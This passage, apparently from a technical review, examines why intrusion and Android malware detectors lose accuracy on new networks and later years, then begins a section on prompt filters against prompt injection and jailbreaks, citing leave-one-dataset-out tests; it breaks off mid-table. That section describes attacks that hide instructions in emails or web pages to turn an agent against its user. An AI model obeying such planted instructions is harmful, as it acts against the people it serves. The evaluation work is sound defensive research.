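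Training a detector usually needs correctly labelled records. Labelling real traffic requires experts, and companies tend to keep their traffic confidential, so many public datasets come from laboratories. Researchers build a network, run ordinary services on it and launch attacks themselves, so they know which records belong to an attack. Edge-IIoTset, for example, contains fourteen kinds of attack staged on a test network of industrial and other connected devices. UGR'16 is a partial exception. It contains four months of real traffic from a Spanish internet provider, but its attacks were either artificial or found by existing detectors.

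The makers of a dataset also decide how much of its traffic is attacks. In the versions that Layeghy and Portmann used for their 2022 study, described below, harmless traffic makes up 96% of UNSW-NB15, 36% of ToN-IoT and 0.4% of BoT-IoT.

Researchers typically train a detector on 70% or 80% of the records and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same machines, services, attack tools and recording settings, so a detector that has learned patterns specific to the laboratory still passes the test.

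### Learning the laboratory

If every attack in a dataset comes from one address, a detector can score perfectly by memorising that address, but it will then miss the same attack from any other machine. Researchers therefore often remove the addresses, but detectors can rely on other fields instead. Engelen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the destination port alone was enough for high accuracy on a widely used dataset, according to *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026).

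Hakim and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by replacing port numbers with four broad categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and above 49151. Their detectors relied on the categories instead. In one of them, a decision tree, the most influential feature was the absence of a destination port. In the training data, 40.5% of attack records had no destination port, compared with only 0.42% and 0.09% in the two test datasets.

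Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that one detector trained on the BoT-IoT dataset identified attacks using only high time-to-live values. Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that starts at a value set by the sender and falls by one at every router. This rule can work in a laboratory where the attacking machines have different settings from the rest or are a different number of routers away, but an attacker elsewhere may not differ in either way.

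### Tests across datasets

A simple yardstick helps in reading the results. A detector that flags every record catches all the attacks, and its precision equals p, the share of attacks in the test data. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This gives 67% when half the records are attacks, 99.8% on BoT-IoT and 7.6% on UNSW-NB15.

Layeghy and Portmann took a million records from each of four datasets, using versions that shared a 43-field format. They trained four kinds of supervised model on labelled attacks and harmless traffic from each dataset, then tested them on the other three. The average F1 was 56.28 percentage points lower on the other datasets. The averages, calculated from the detailed results, were 88.0% on the same dataset and 31.8% on the others.

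Layeghy and Portmann also tested three unsupervised models, which learned only from harmless traffic and flagged departures from it. In principle, such models cannot learn the habits of a laboratory's attackers. Their average F1 fell by only 28.33 points on other networks, from 70.1% to 41.8%, and Layeghy and Portmann concluded that they generalise better than supervised ones. However, these tests used class-balanced copies of the datasets, on which flagging everything scores 67%. Two of the three models averaged just over 67% on their own data, so they showed little detection ability even before the move. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that unsupervised detection is a remedy.

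Transfer also seemed to work in only one direction. One tree-based model trained on UNSW-NB15 scored 94.83% on BoT-IoT, while the same design trained on BoT-IoT scored 4.90% on UNSW-NB15. Both scores are below what flagging all traffic as attacks would achieve. Layeghy and Portmann attribute the difference to the time-to-live rule, but much of it could come from the share of attacks in each dataset.

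In 2024, Cantone and colleagues trained four classifiers on one dataset from an office-type network and tested them on three others. Hakim and colleagues report that detectors that had been nearly perfect did no better than chance in these tests, and that Cantone's team attributed the drop to anomalies specific to each dataset.

More recent tests have found similar failures. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON IoT. When it was trained and tested on the same dataset, its accuracy was 95.08% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON IoT. When it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON IoT, its accuracy was 38.07%, and in the other direction it was 39.54%, both below the 50% that a coin toss would average.

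The drop comes from both the change of dataset and the use of fewer fields, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Hossain and colleagues used all the fields when testing within each dataset, but only the seven shared fields when testing across datasets. A within-dataset test on the same seven fields would have shown how much removing the other fields lowered accuracy.

Another model, logistic regression, reached 77.79% accuracy when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON IoT. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 99.9% of the TON IoT records as attacks. Roughly 78% of the records were attacks, so the model could reach that accuracy while barely distinguishing attacks from normal traffic.

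Hakim and colleagues studied detectors of 5 to 8 kilobytes, meant for industrial equipment with little computing power. They trained four designs on Edge-IIoTset and tested them unchanged on Gotham 2025, which contains traffic from 104 devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control test network. The table gives F1 scores measured at each new dataset's natural share of attacks. The last row is calculated from the formula above.

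| Detector | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | WUSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |
| Flags everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

About half the Edge-IIoTset test records were attacks, compared with 10.6% in Gotham and 7.3% in WUSTL. But this label shift explains little of the fall in F1. If the decision tree had kept its original recall and false-alarm rate, its F1 on WUSTL would have been about 0.93, but it flagged almost every WUSTL record as an attack.

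Hakim and colleagues also report that the ranking of the two networks reversed in class-balanced tests, where the decision tree scored 0.530 on WUSTL and 0.171 on Gotham. But their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that attacks made up 37% and 10% of these samples, so neither was balanced. Flagging every record as an attack would have scored about 0.54 and 0.19, so the reversal reflects the share of attacks in each sample more than the difficulty of detecting them on each network.

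### Three explanations for the fall

If flawed datasets are to blame, the detectors have learned shortcuts that developers could remove. The port and time-to-live results are direct evidence of such shortcuts. But removing the known ones may not be enough. Hakim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bilal and colleagues that excluded addresses and ports, yet F1 still fell by up to 30 points when detectors moved from one industrial dataset to another.

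Intrusion detectors would struggle on a new network even if the datasets were perfect, because harmless traffic in a factory may not resemble harmless traffic in an office. Recording software adds to these differences. WUSTL's had not saved four fields that Edge-IIoTset and Gotham include, so Hakim and colleagues filled them with zeros. Recording differences can't fully explain the problem, though, because performance also collapsed in Layeghy and Portmann's experiment, where all four datasets shared a format. Their experiment can't separate the effects of artificial patterns in laboratory traffic from those of differences that would exist between two working companies.

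Attacks absent from training are the third possible cause. About 93% of BoT-IoT consists of attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic, so a detector trained on it has little chance to learn to recognize break-ins. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this cause more directly with XeNIDS, a framework for combining records from different networks. They took the harmless traffic for both training and testing from the same network and changed only the attacks.

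One home network came from CTU13, a dataset whose attacks all involve botnets, groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. Detectors trained on it had an F1 of 98.1% on those attacks, but only 38.1% on denial-of-service attacks from other datasets. The harmless traffic was the same in both tests, so the unfamiliar attacks must have caused most of this drop, though the attack records also carried traces of the networks they came from. Some knowledge did carry over, since detectors trained on a version of ToN-IoT without botnets scored 82.1% on botnets from other datasets. These scores are somewhat optimistic because XeNIDS used labelled examples of each new attack to choose the best detector for it.

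### Training on several networks

If a detector does poorly because its training data lacks certain attacks, a company could add examples from other networks. Apruzzese and colleagues trained additional detectors on harmless traffic from the home network and attacks from other networks. For the CTU13 network, the F1 score on denial-of-service attacks rose from 38.1% to 99.9%. The false-positive rate stayed below 0.1% on all but one network.

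These scores may overstate how well the detectors recognise attacks. Every borrowed attack came from a foreign network and every harmless record from the home network, so a detector could succeed by identifying where a record came from. The Android detectors that told new apps from old had a similar shortcut. When Apruzzese and colleagues compared detectors for one botnet across four home networks, the fields that mattered most differed between detectors, and the researchers could not rule out traces of the original network in the data. They propose that a network's owner infect some of its own machines and check whether the detector flags them. They could not do this themselves, partly because the servers that controlled the botnet no longer exist.

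Merging whole datasets avoids part of this problem, because each network then contributes both harmless traffic and attacks. In *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration*, Magán-Carrión, Urda and colleagues (2021) merged UGR'16, UNSW-NB15 and an older dataset, NSL-KDD, into a training set called UNK21. Because the three datasets had different fields, the team grouped the records into batches and counted how often certain values occurred in each batch. They then divided the counts by the batch size to put them on a common scale.

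Each detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of a class above a random example of anything else. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Before merging, detectors averaged 0.905 on their own datasets and 0.533 on the others. The table shows how well random forests recognised port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open services.

| Test data | Trained on the same dataset | Best result from another dataset | Trained on UNK21 |
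|---|---|---|---|
| UGR'16 | 0.997 | 0.398 | 0.991 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.911 | 0.562 | 0.780 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.707 | 0.562 | 0.607 |

Detectors trained on the merged set did better than those trained on a single dataset from another network, but worse than those trained on the network's own data. Magán-Carrión and colleagues tested the merged set only on networks whose data it included, so a detector could do well by learning separate rules for each source. The sources were easy to tell apart. In this version, one batch summarised 197,541 connections from UGR'16 but only 7 from NSL-KDD, so the NSL-KDD values could only be multiples of one-seventh. To show that merging helps on an unfamiliar network, the team would have to train on two datasets and test on the third, much as researchers hold out whole datasets when they test prompt filters.

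### Retraining on the new network

A company can also label some of its own traffic and update the detector with it. Hakim and colleagues tried this on Gotham with up to 14,805 labelled records, and tested the updated detector on a separate half of the data.

| Detector | F1 before | After 2,961 records | After 14,805 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | No improvement | 0.638 |
| Recurrent neural network | About 0.28 | 0.585 | 0.429 |
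| Feed-forward neural network | 0.264 | Little change | 0.289 |
| Convolutional neural network | About 0.19 | No improvement | No improvement |

Even the best result was far below the 0.97 the detectors had reached on Edge-IIoTset. The decision tree had an advantage because the researchers rebuilt it from the old and new data together but updated the neural networks on the new records alone. The recurrent network's later decline is unexplained, though Hakim and colleagues suspect it was caused by how they reweighted attack and harmless records for each sample size.

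Labelling thousands of records may also be slow. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an estimate that a company can label 80 malware samples a day. At that rate, 2,961 records would take 37 days, although a network record may take more or less time than a malware sample.

Retraining a detector on local data is a reasonable way to adapt it, but success on that network does not show that the detector would work on another. Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, report accuracies of 99.84% on CICIDS2018 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15 under the heading "Cross-Dataset Generalization". However, they trained a separate model on each dataset, with different numbers of layers and different methods for handling rare attacks, and tested neither model on the other's dataset. Both figures therefore measure what Ben-David and colleagues call source error, and the target error is unknown.

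The results show that a similar design can learn either dataset when it has labelled examples from that dataset. A test of transfer would run the trained model, without retraining, on records from the other network. Islam and Saha padded the UNSW-NB15 records with zeros so that they had 66 columns, like those of CICIDS2018, but a transfer test would also need each column to mean the same thing in both datasets.

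The difference matters because Islam and Saha fully automate the response to any classification with a confidence of at least 0.95. They did not measure how often such classifications would be wrong on an unfamiliar network, where false alerts could lead an agent to shut down healthy computers, as happened at KTH.

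## Malware detectors tested on later years

Intrusion detectors lost accuracy when researchers moved them to another network, but a malware detector can lose accuracy even in the same setting because both malicious and harmless programs change over time. Android apps are convenient for measuring this because AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of dated apps.

The detectors in this section examine an app without running it. Most unpack the app and record the permissions it requests, the Android functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. Each possible item becomes a feature, set to 1 if the app has it and 0 if not. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Researchers usually count an app as harmless if no program flags it and as malicious if at least four do, and they leave out apps flagged by one to three.

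### How a random split reveals the future

In a common test called ten-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle their apps and divide them into ten parts. They train the detector on nine parts and test it on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested it on every part.

Malware tends to come in families of closely related programs. Suppose a family of 20 apps first appears in March 2016. When one of them is in the test part, about 17 of the other 19 will be in the training parts, so the detector only has to recognise a close relative. A detector trained in February 2016 would have had none of them in its training data.

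To prevent this, Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules in *TESSERACT*:

1. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise, the detector may score well by telling old apps from new ones.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in real use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on 10%.

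The third rule applies only to the test data. Developers can still change the share of malware in the training data, which makes a detector more or less likely to flag an app.

### Measuring decline over time

A single score for two years of apps would hide any decline, so Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the score separately for each month. They then summarise the results as the area under time (AUT). If f₁, f₂, …, f_N are the scores for N months, then

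AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

The AUT is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. If the monthly F1 scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 2.10 / 3 = 0.70.

A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT, but by the fourth month a company would much prefer it to the one that had fallen to 0.5. AUT is useful for comparing detectors over the same period, while the monthly scores show when a detector needs updating.

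### Published detectors under the new rules

Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to two well-known detectors from the 2010s. DREBIN uses the features described above and gives each one a weight. MaMaDroid tracks which kinds of Android function call which others. The dataset contained 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
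|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row follows all three rules. Most of the errors in that row were missed malware. DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones.

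The share of malware in the data affected scores as much as the dates did. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a test set in which 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share to 90% in both training and testing, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even though the training apps were older than the test apps. Those scores are close to the 0.95 that a program would get by flagging every app as malware.

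The rules also changed which detector looked best. A neural network that used DREBIN's features had done about as well as DREBIN in cross-validation. DREBIN led for the first few months of the two later years, but the neural network had the higher AUT over the whole period, at 0.64 compared with 0.58.

Discarding some of the harmless training apps raised the AUT of DREBIN and MaMaDroid without any new labels, but it also caused more false alarms. When 25% of the remaining training apps were malicious, DREBIN's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.62. It missed 1,036 fewer malicious apps but wrongly flagged 1,191 more harmless ones. When 50% were malicious, MaMaDroid's AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160.

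In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and again found that performance could fall by up to 50% under realistic conditions. Drift was less pronounced in Windows programs and PDF files.

### Twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period, with 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. Of these, 369,906 are malicious. The malware includes 1,380 known families, plus about 150,000 apps that the researchers could not group with any others.

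Four kinds of detector were trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, with the last month of each year held back for testing. The same detectors were then tested on apps from later years without being updated.

| Detector | F1, 2013–14 | F1, 2016–17 | F1, 2018–25 | Malware missed, 2013–14 | Malware missed, 2016–17 | Malware missed, 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
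| Neural network | 97.2% | 56.6% | 47.6% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 64.4% |
| XGBoost | 97.1% | 55.8% | 42.8% | 2.2% | 53.8% | 68.1% |
| Linear model | 95.0% | 52.9% | 41.9% | 4.8% | 55.6% | 69.9% |

The false-alarm rate stayed low, and for LightGBM it fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. A company that monitored only false alarms would not have noticed that its detector had come to miss most malware.

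The F1 scores make the decline look somewhat larger than it was. The first column includes apps from December 2013, which the detectors classified after training on most of 2014, so it breaks TESSERACT's first rule. The share of malware also varied greatly, at 48% in 2022 but 1.6% in 2024, and the 2025 data contain only 23 malicious apps. A detector that always caught 36% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless apps would have an F1 of about 0.52 in 2022, 0.34 in 2024 and 0.03 in 2025. Haque and colleagues treat the sharp fall in F1 from 2023 to 2024 as a sign of drift, but the scarcity of malware could explain part of it.

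The proportion of malware missed rose from under 5% to well over half for every detector. This is better evidence because the proportion does not depend on how common malware is. The rise was not steady, so a detector's age is only a rough guide to how well it still works. For LightGBM, the standard deviation across years and repeated runs was 31 points in 2016–17 and 23 points in 2018–25. F1 also recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022 after a low point in 2018.

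Doubtful labels don't seem to be the main cause of the drop in performance. Haque and colleagues repeated the test with malware that exactly four antivirus programs had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to thirteen, and performance fell steeply each time.

### Which features changed

To compare two years, Haque and colleagues calculated the Jeffreys divergence of the features. If a share p of apps has a certain feature in one year and a share q has it in another, the divergence for that feature is

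J = (p − q) ln(p / q) + (q − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

J is zero if the shares are equal. If 10% of apps request a permission in one year and 40% do in another, J is about 0.54. In LAMDA, divergence generally grew with the gap between years, reaching 7.0 between 2014 and 2025. The changes were especially large from 2022 onwards.

Permissions changed in importance over time, and so did intent filters, which declare the kinds of request an app can respond to. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, gives an example of how this can happen. An early version of a malicious app might send stolen data by text message, while a later one might use an encrypted web connection. The later version doesn't need permission to send texts, so a detector can no longer rely on that permission as a clue.

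Only ten malware families appeared in every year of LAMDA up to 2024. Six of them, including Airpush and Plankton, kept fairly stable features. Three others, Umpay, Fakeapp and Dnotua, changed sharply around 2017 and 2018.

Haque and colleagues also estimated, for each month, which 100 features contributed most to a detector's decisions. They measured the difference between consecutive months' lists as 1 minus the fraction of features on either list that were on both. The difference was close to 0.9 in most months, so only about 18 of the 100 features stayed on the list. Each estimate used only 100 test apps, so some of this turnover could be due to chance.

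### One month of updating

Developers can update a detector with newly labelled apps, but labelling takes time. Analysts working at the rate mentioned earlier, 80 samples a day, cannot keep up with the more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps that appear each month. Developers therefore have to choose a few useful apps to label. For example, a company that receives 3,000 new apps in June might be able to label only 50 of them.

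1. **Score.** The detector, trained on apps up to the end of May, gives each June app a probability of being malicious. The company blocks or allows the apps accordingly.
2. **Choose.** The company picks 50 apps for analysts to check. In uncertainty sampling, the most common method, it picks those with probabilities closest to 50%. Out of four apps at 97%, 52%, 45% and 8%, it would choose the second and third.
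3. **Label.** Analysts decide whether each chosen app is malicious. At 80 a day, this takes less than a day.
4. **Retrain.** Developers add the 50 apps to the training data and update the detector.
5. **Test.** The updated detector scores July's apps before any of them enter the training data.

This approach is called active learning, and the 50 labels are the labelling budget.

Step 4 can cause forgetting if developers train only on new apps. Haque and colleagues tested this with LAMDA by updating a neural network one year at a time and measuring its average F1 across all years. After the 2022 update, a network trained only on each new year's apps scored 75.9%. Storing 200 older apps from each update raised this to 77.0%, while retraining on everything gave 85.0%. Forgetting did much more harm when the network had to name the malware family, with corresponding scores of 53.9%, 54.7% and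 77.0%.

### How much each label helps

Pendlebury and colleagues ran this cycle with DREBIN for 24 months, using uncertainty sampling. The third column assumes 80 labels a day.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over 24 months | Working days | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.708 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.782 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.796 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.821 |
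| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.818 |

The first 709 labels, about 30 a month, produced more than half of the total improvement. Labelling more than 25% of the apps made no further difference. The choice of detector mattered more than having many labels. MaMaDroid reached only 0.679 with every app labelled, less than DREBIN with 709 labels.

The comparison shows that a few recent labels help a great deal. Because it did not include a detector updated with randomly chosen apps, it does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing uncertain ones.

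Pendlebury and colleagues also let the detectors refuse to classify apps when their confidence was low. DREBIN's AUT rose to 0.717 without retraining, but it quarantined 10,283 apps that people would eventually have to check, more than 14 times as many as analysts labelled to reach an AUT of 0.708. MaMaDroid's AUT fell to 0.280 with the same approach, even though it quarantined 3,595 apps.

### Labels that the detector assigns itself

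With a labelling budget of 50, a company leaves 2,950 of its 3,000 June apps unlabelled. Semi-supervised learning trains the detector on those apps too. CITADEL does this by adapting FixMatch, a method developed for images.

CITADEL makes two altered copies of each unlabelled app. Each feature has a 1% chance of flipping between 0 and 1 in the mild copy and a 5% chance in the strong copy. With LAMDA's 4,561 features, that is about 46 changes in the mild copy and 228 in the strong one. If the detector's confidence in its answer for the mild copy is at least 95%, it trains on the strong copy with that answer as the label. This makes the detector more likely to rely on several clues, since any one of them may be missing from the strong copy.

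The kind of alteration matters. When Haque and colleagues used FixMatch with alterations designed for images, the detector classified every app as harmless.

Self-assigned labels can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose the detector labels 2,000 of the June apps with at least 95% confidence, and 98% of those labels are correct. The other 40 are wrong, nearly as many as the 50 labels that come from analysts. If most of the 40 belong to one new malware family that looks harmless, training on them raises the detector's confidence that the family is harmless. Haque and colleagues mention this risk of "self-poisoning" in connection with DroidEvolver, an earlier detector that trained on its own labels.

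Analysts could catch such errors only if they saw the apps. CITADEL tries to make this more likely by giving every unlabelled app a score and sending those with the highest scores to analysts:

score = (1 − margin) + distance + (1 − confidence)

Confidence is the probability of the more likely class, and the margin is the difference between the two classes' probabilities. Distance is how far the app is from the nearest labelled app in the detector's internal representation. CITADEL rescales each to between 0 and 1 before adding them.

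With only two classes, the first and third criteria are the same, although Haque and colleagues describe all three as complementary. If the confidence is c, the margin is c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, which is identical to the confidence after rescaling. The formula therefore counts uncertainty twice and unfamiliarity once. A familiar app with confidence near 50% scores about 2 out of 3, while an app from a new family that the detector confidently considers harmless can score at most about 1, however unfamiliar it is. This makes such new apps among the least likely to reach an analyst, even though they are the most likely to get a wrong label when the detector labels them itself.

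### Results at equal budgets

Haque and colleagues compared CITADEL with earlier methods at budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month. The table shows average monthly F1 on API Graph, which covers 2012 to 2018 and is about 10% malware, and on LAMDA. The linear model uses plain uncertainty sampling. Chen-AL first trains the detector to place similar apps close together, then selects apps whose predictions are uncertain. MORSE, another adaptation of FixMatch, is designed to cope with wrong labels.

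| Dataset | Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API Graph | Linear model | 87.1% | 87.4% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| API Graph | Chen-AL | 89.2% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| API Graph | MORSE | 88.8% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| API Graph | CITADEL | 90.1% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| LAMDA | Linear model | 37.1% | 37.3% | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| LAMDA | Chen-AL | 37.4% | 38.5% | 41.0% | 43.0% |
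| LAMDA | MORSE | 61.4% | 62.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| LAMDA | CITADEL | 70.9% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 77.7% |

On API Graph, CITADEL's lead over Chen-AL was only about one point at each labeling budget. CITADEL did better with 50 labels a month than the linear model did with 400, so choosing it over the linear model could save a company 350 labels a month.

CITADEL's much larger lead on LAMDA calls for some caution because two of the methods it beat did very poorly there. With 50 labels a month, the linear model wrongly flagged 88% of harmless apps and Chen-AL wrongly flagged 94%. Judging by the yearly shares of malware, a program that flagged every app would average an F1 of roughly 48%, higher than either method at any budget. Chen-AL wrongly flagged only 1.7% of harmless apps without updates, so the updating seems to have gone wrong. MORSE is a more useful comparison because it did work on LAMDA,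 and CITADEL beat it by 9.5 to 13.2 points.

Extra labels brought diminishing returns here too. Without updates, CITADEL scored 30.9% on LAMDA. With 50 human labels a month, plus its own labels for other new apps, it scored 70.9%. Raising the number of human labels to 400 a month added only 6.8 points. With the most human labels, it still missed 24% of malware and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless apps.

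Labels from the original period helped much less. When Haque and colleagues tested CITADEL without updates, its F1 on later LAMDA apps was 34.3% with 30% of the 2013 training data labelled and 33.1% with 90% labelled. This fits the bound from Ben-David and colleagues, in which more data from the source domain cannot remove the distance between that domain and the target.

### When labels arrive late

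These experiments assume that the correct label is available in the month an analyst asks for it. In practice, antivirus companies may take weeks to agree on how to label a new variant, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite research showing that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle. They ended their dataset in 2016 partly so that the verdicts would be reliable. As a result, although the apps were in chronological order, the simulated analysts had some labels that real analysts would not yet have had.

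LAMDA shows how much antivirus verdicts can change. Haque and colleagues compared older VirusTotal results with newer ones. For 78% of the malware from 2013, the number of antivirus programs that flagged the app had risen by more than half. But about 5% of the apps labelled malicious in 2017 no longer had any flags.

The harm from late labels depends on how quickly the detector declines. In the earlier example, F1 was 0.9 in the first month after training, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If labels arrive immediately and each monthly update fully restores the detector, F1 stays at 0.9. If labels arrive two months late, the detector always performs as it would in its third month, with an F1 of 0.6, even if the company retrains it every month. A larger budget would not fix this, but faster labels for a small number of apps might.

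### Retraining only when the data change

A company could label fewer apps by retraining only when new apps start to look different. One way to detect this is CADE, which measures how far each app is from the centre of the nearest known class and compares that distance with the usual spread of distances in the class. As a simplified example, suppose apps in a class have a median distance of 10 from its centre, and the median departure from that figure is 2. A new app at a distance of 18 has a score of (18 − 10) / 2 = 4. In the LAMDA experiments, any score above 3.5 counted as drift.

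The company might then retrain when, say, more than 5% of a month's apps exceed this limit. The company would use fewer labels in quiet periods, but a new version of Android might make many harmless apps look unfamiliar and trigger unnecessary retraining. Malware that closely resembled ordinary apps would not trigger retraining even when it was needed.

CADE's results also varied greatly between datasets. When Haque and colleagues used it to adapt a detector, F1 was 89.0% on API Graph but only 44.1% on LAMDA, where the detector missed 47% of malware and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless apps. In the CITADEL comparison, using CADE's measure of unfamiliarity to choose 50 apps to label each month scored 83.9% on API Graph, lower than the linear model with plain uncertainty sampling. That comparison tested ways of choosing apps to label and updated every detector monthly, so it doesn't show whether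 a company could safely skip months.

### Updating and hardening

A detector that keeps up with each month's new malware may still fail when someone deliberately alters an app to evade it. Developers can harden a detector against this by training it to recognise altered versions of known malware. Pendlebury and colleagues describe such attacks as an artificial, worst-case form of concept drift, which might suggest that updating and hardening each help with both problems.

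Research from August 2026 found that updating a malware detector for drift barely reduced evasion, and hardening it against evasion barely slowed its decline over time. Only a method that combined the two preserved performance both over time and against evasion.

A likely reason is that updating and hardening train the detector on different apps. Updating adds malware that has already appeared, and most of its authors were not trying to evade this particular detector. An attacker who studies the updated detector can look for its remaining weaknesses. Hardening adds variations on old malware, but a new family may use functions that none of them contain.

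CITADEL's random alterations are unlikely to close this gap. They make a detector less dependent on any single feature, but an attacker chooses changes specifically to evade detection. If an evasion depended on changing ten particular features, random flipping at a 5% rate would produce that combination in about one of every ten trillion copies. Retraining a detector on artificial versions of attacks it missed is more targeted, but someone must find those attacks first.

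Keeping a detector up to date and making it hard to evade can also compete for analysts' time. An analyst who spends a day labelling June's uncertain apps has less time to look for ways past the detector, which can have a good AUT even if nobody has tested it for evasion. Developers also have to repeat the evasion tests after each update, because retraining changes which apps the detector gets wrong.

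## Prompt filters faced with new attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the email, web pages or documents an agent reads, to make it act against its user. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to ignore its safety rules. Developers often respond to both with a prompt filter, which screens the model's input or output.

Prompt filters often get nearly perfect scores in published tests, but the scores fall when researchers test them on data from an unfamiliar source, or when an attacker can watch how the defence responds and revise the attack. As with malware detectors, a filter that does well on one of these two tests may not do well on the other.

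### Learning the source instead of the attack

Suppose a developer trains a filter on four invented datasets of 1,000 texts each.

| Dataset | Contents | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Office mail | Ordinary emails from a real company | Harmless |
| Questions | Everyday questions to a chatbot | Harmless |
| Requests | Requests for help with crimes | Malicious |
| Contest mail | Emails with hidden instructions, written for a contest | Malicious |

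All the contest emails mention the same fictional company, and none of the office emails do. The filter can therefore label every email correctly by checking for the company's name. If the developer shuffles the 4,000 texts and tests the filter on a fifth of them, it can score 100% without learning anything about hidden instructions.

The developer leaves the contest mail out of training and uses it as the test. All the emails remaining in training are harmless, so the filter learns to treat emails as safe and lets all 1,000 attacks through. If the developer leaves out the office mail instead, the only emails in training are attacks, and the filter blocks all 1,000 harmless ones. Even if the filter makes no mistakes on the other two datasets when they are left out, its average accuracy across all four is 50%.

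In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains a filter on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one, repeating this with a new filter for each dataset. Researchers similarly test an intrusion detector on a network other than the one it was trained on.

### Eighteen datasets, one left out at a time

Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, applied this test in *When Benchmarks Lie* to 18 public datasets, including office emails, general questions, harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections in tool responses. The datasets contained about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two that were nearly the same, which left 17 to test.

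The filters used a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates as it processes a text. Fomin trained a logistic regression on the list from the end of the user's message. The regression scores the text by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The main language model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

The ROC curve plots the share of attacks a filter catches against the share of harmless texts it blocks, at every possible score threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text.

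The filter's AUC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. This means that it scored the harmless text as more suspicious than the attack in 88 of every 1,000 pairs of one attack and one harmless text, instead of 4.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so they have no AUC of their own. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 filters to calculate a single AUC. If the filters scored texts on slightly different scales, pooling could itself have lowered the AUC. But accuracy also fell on each of the six datasets that came with an official test set.

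| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office email) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little. The Enron result would matter most to a company, since the filter went from blocking 0.8% of ordinary emails to 17.4%.

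Fomin found the same pattern with three other language models.

| Language model | AUC, same datasets in training | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
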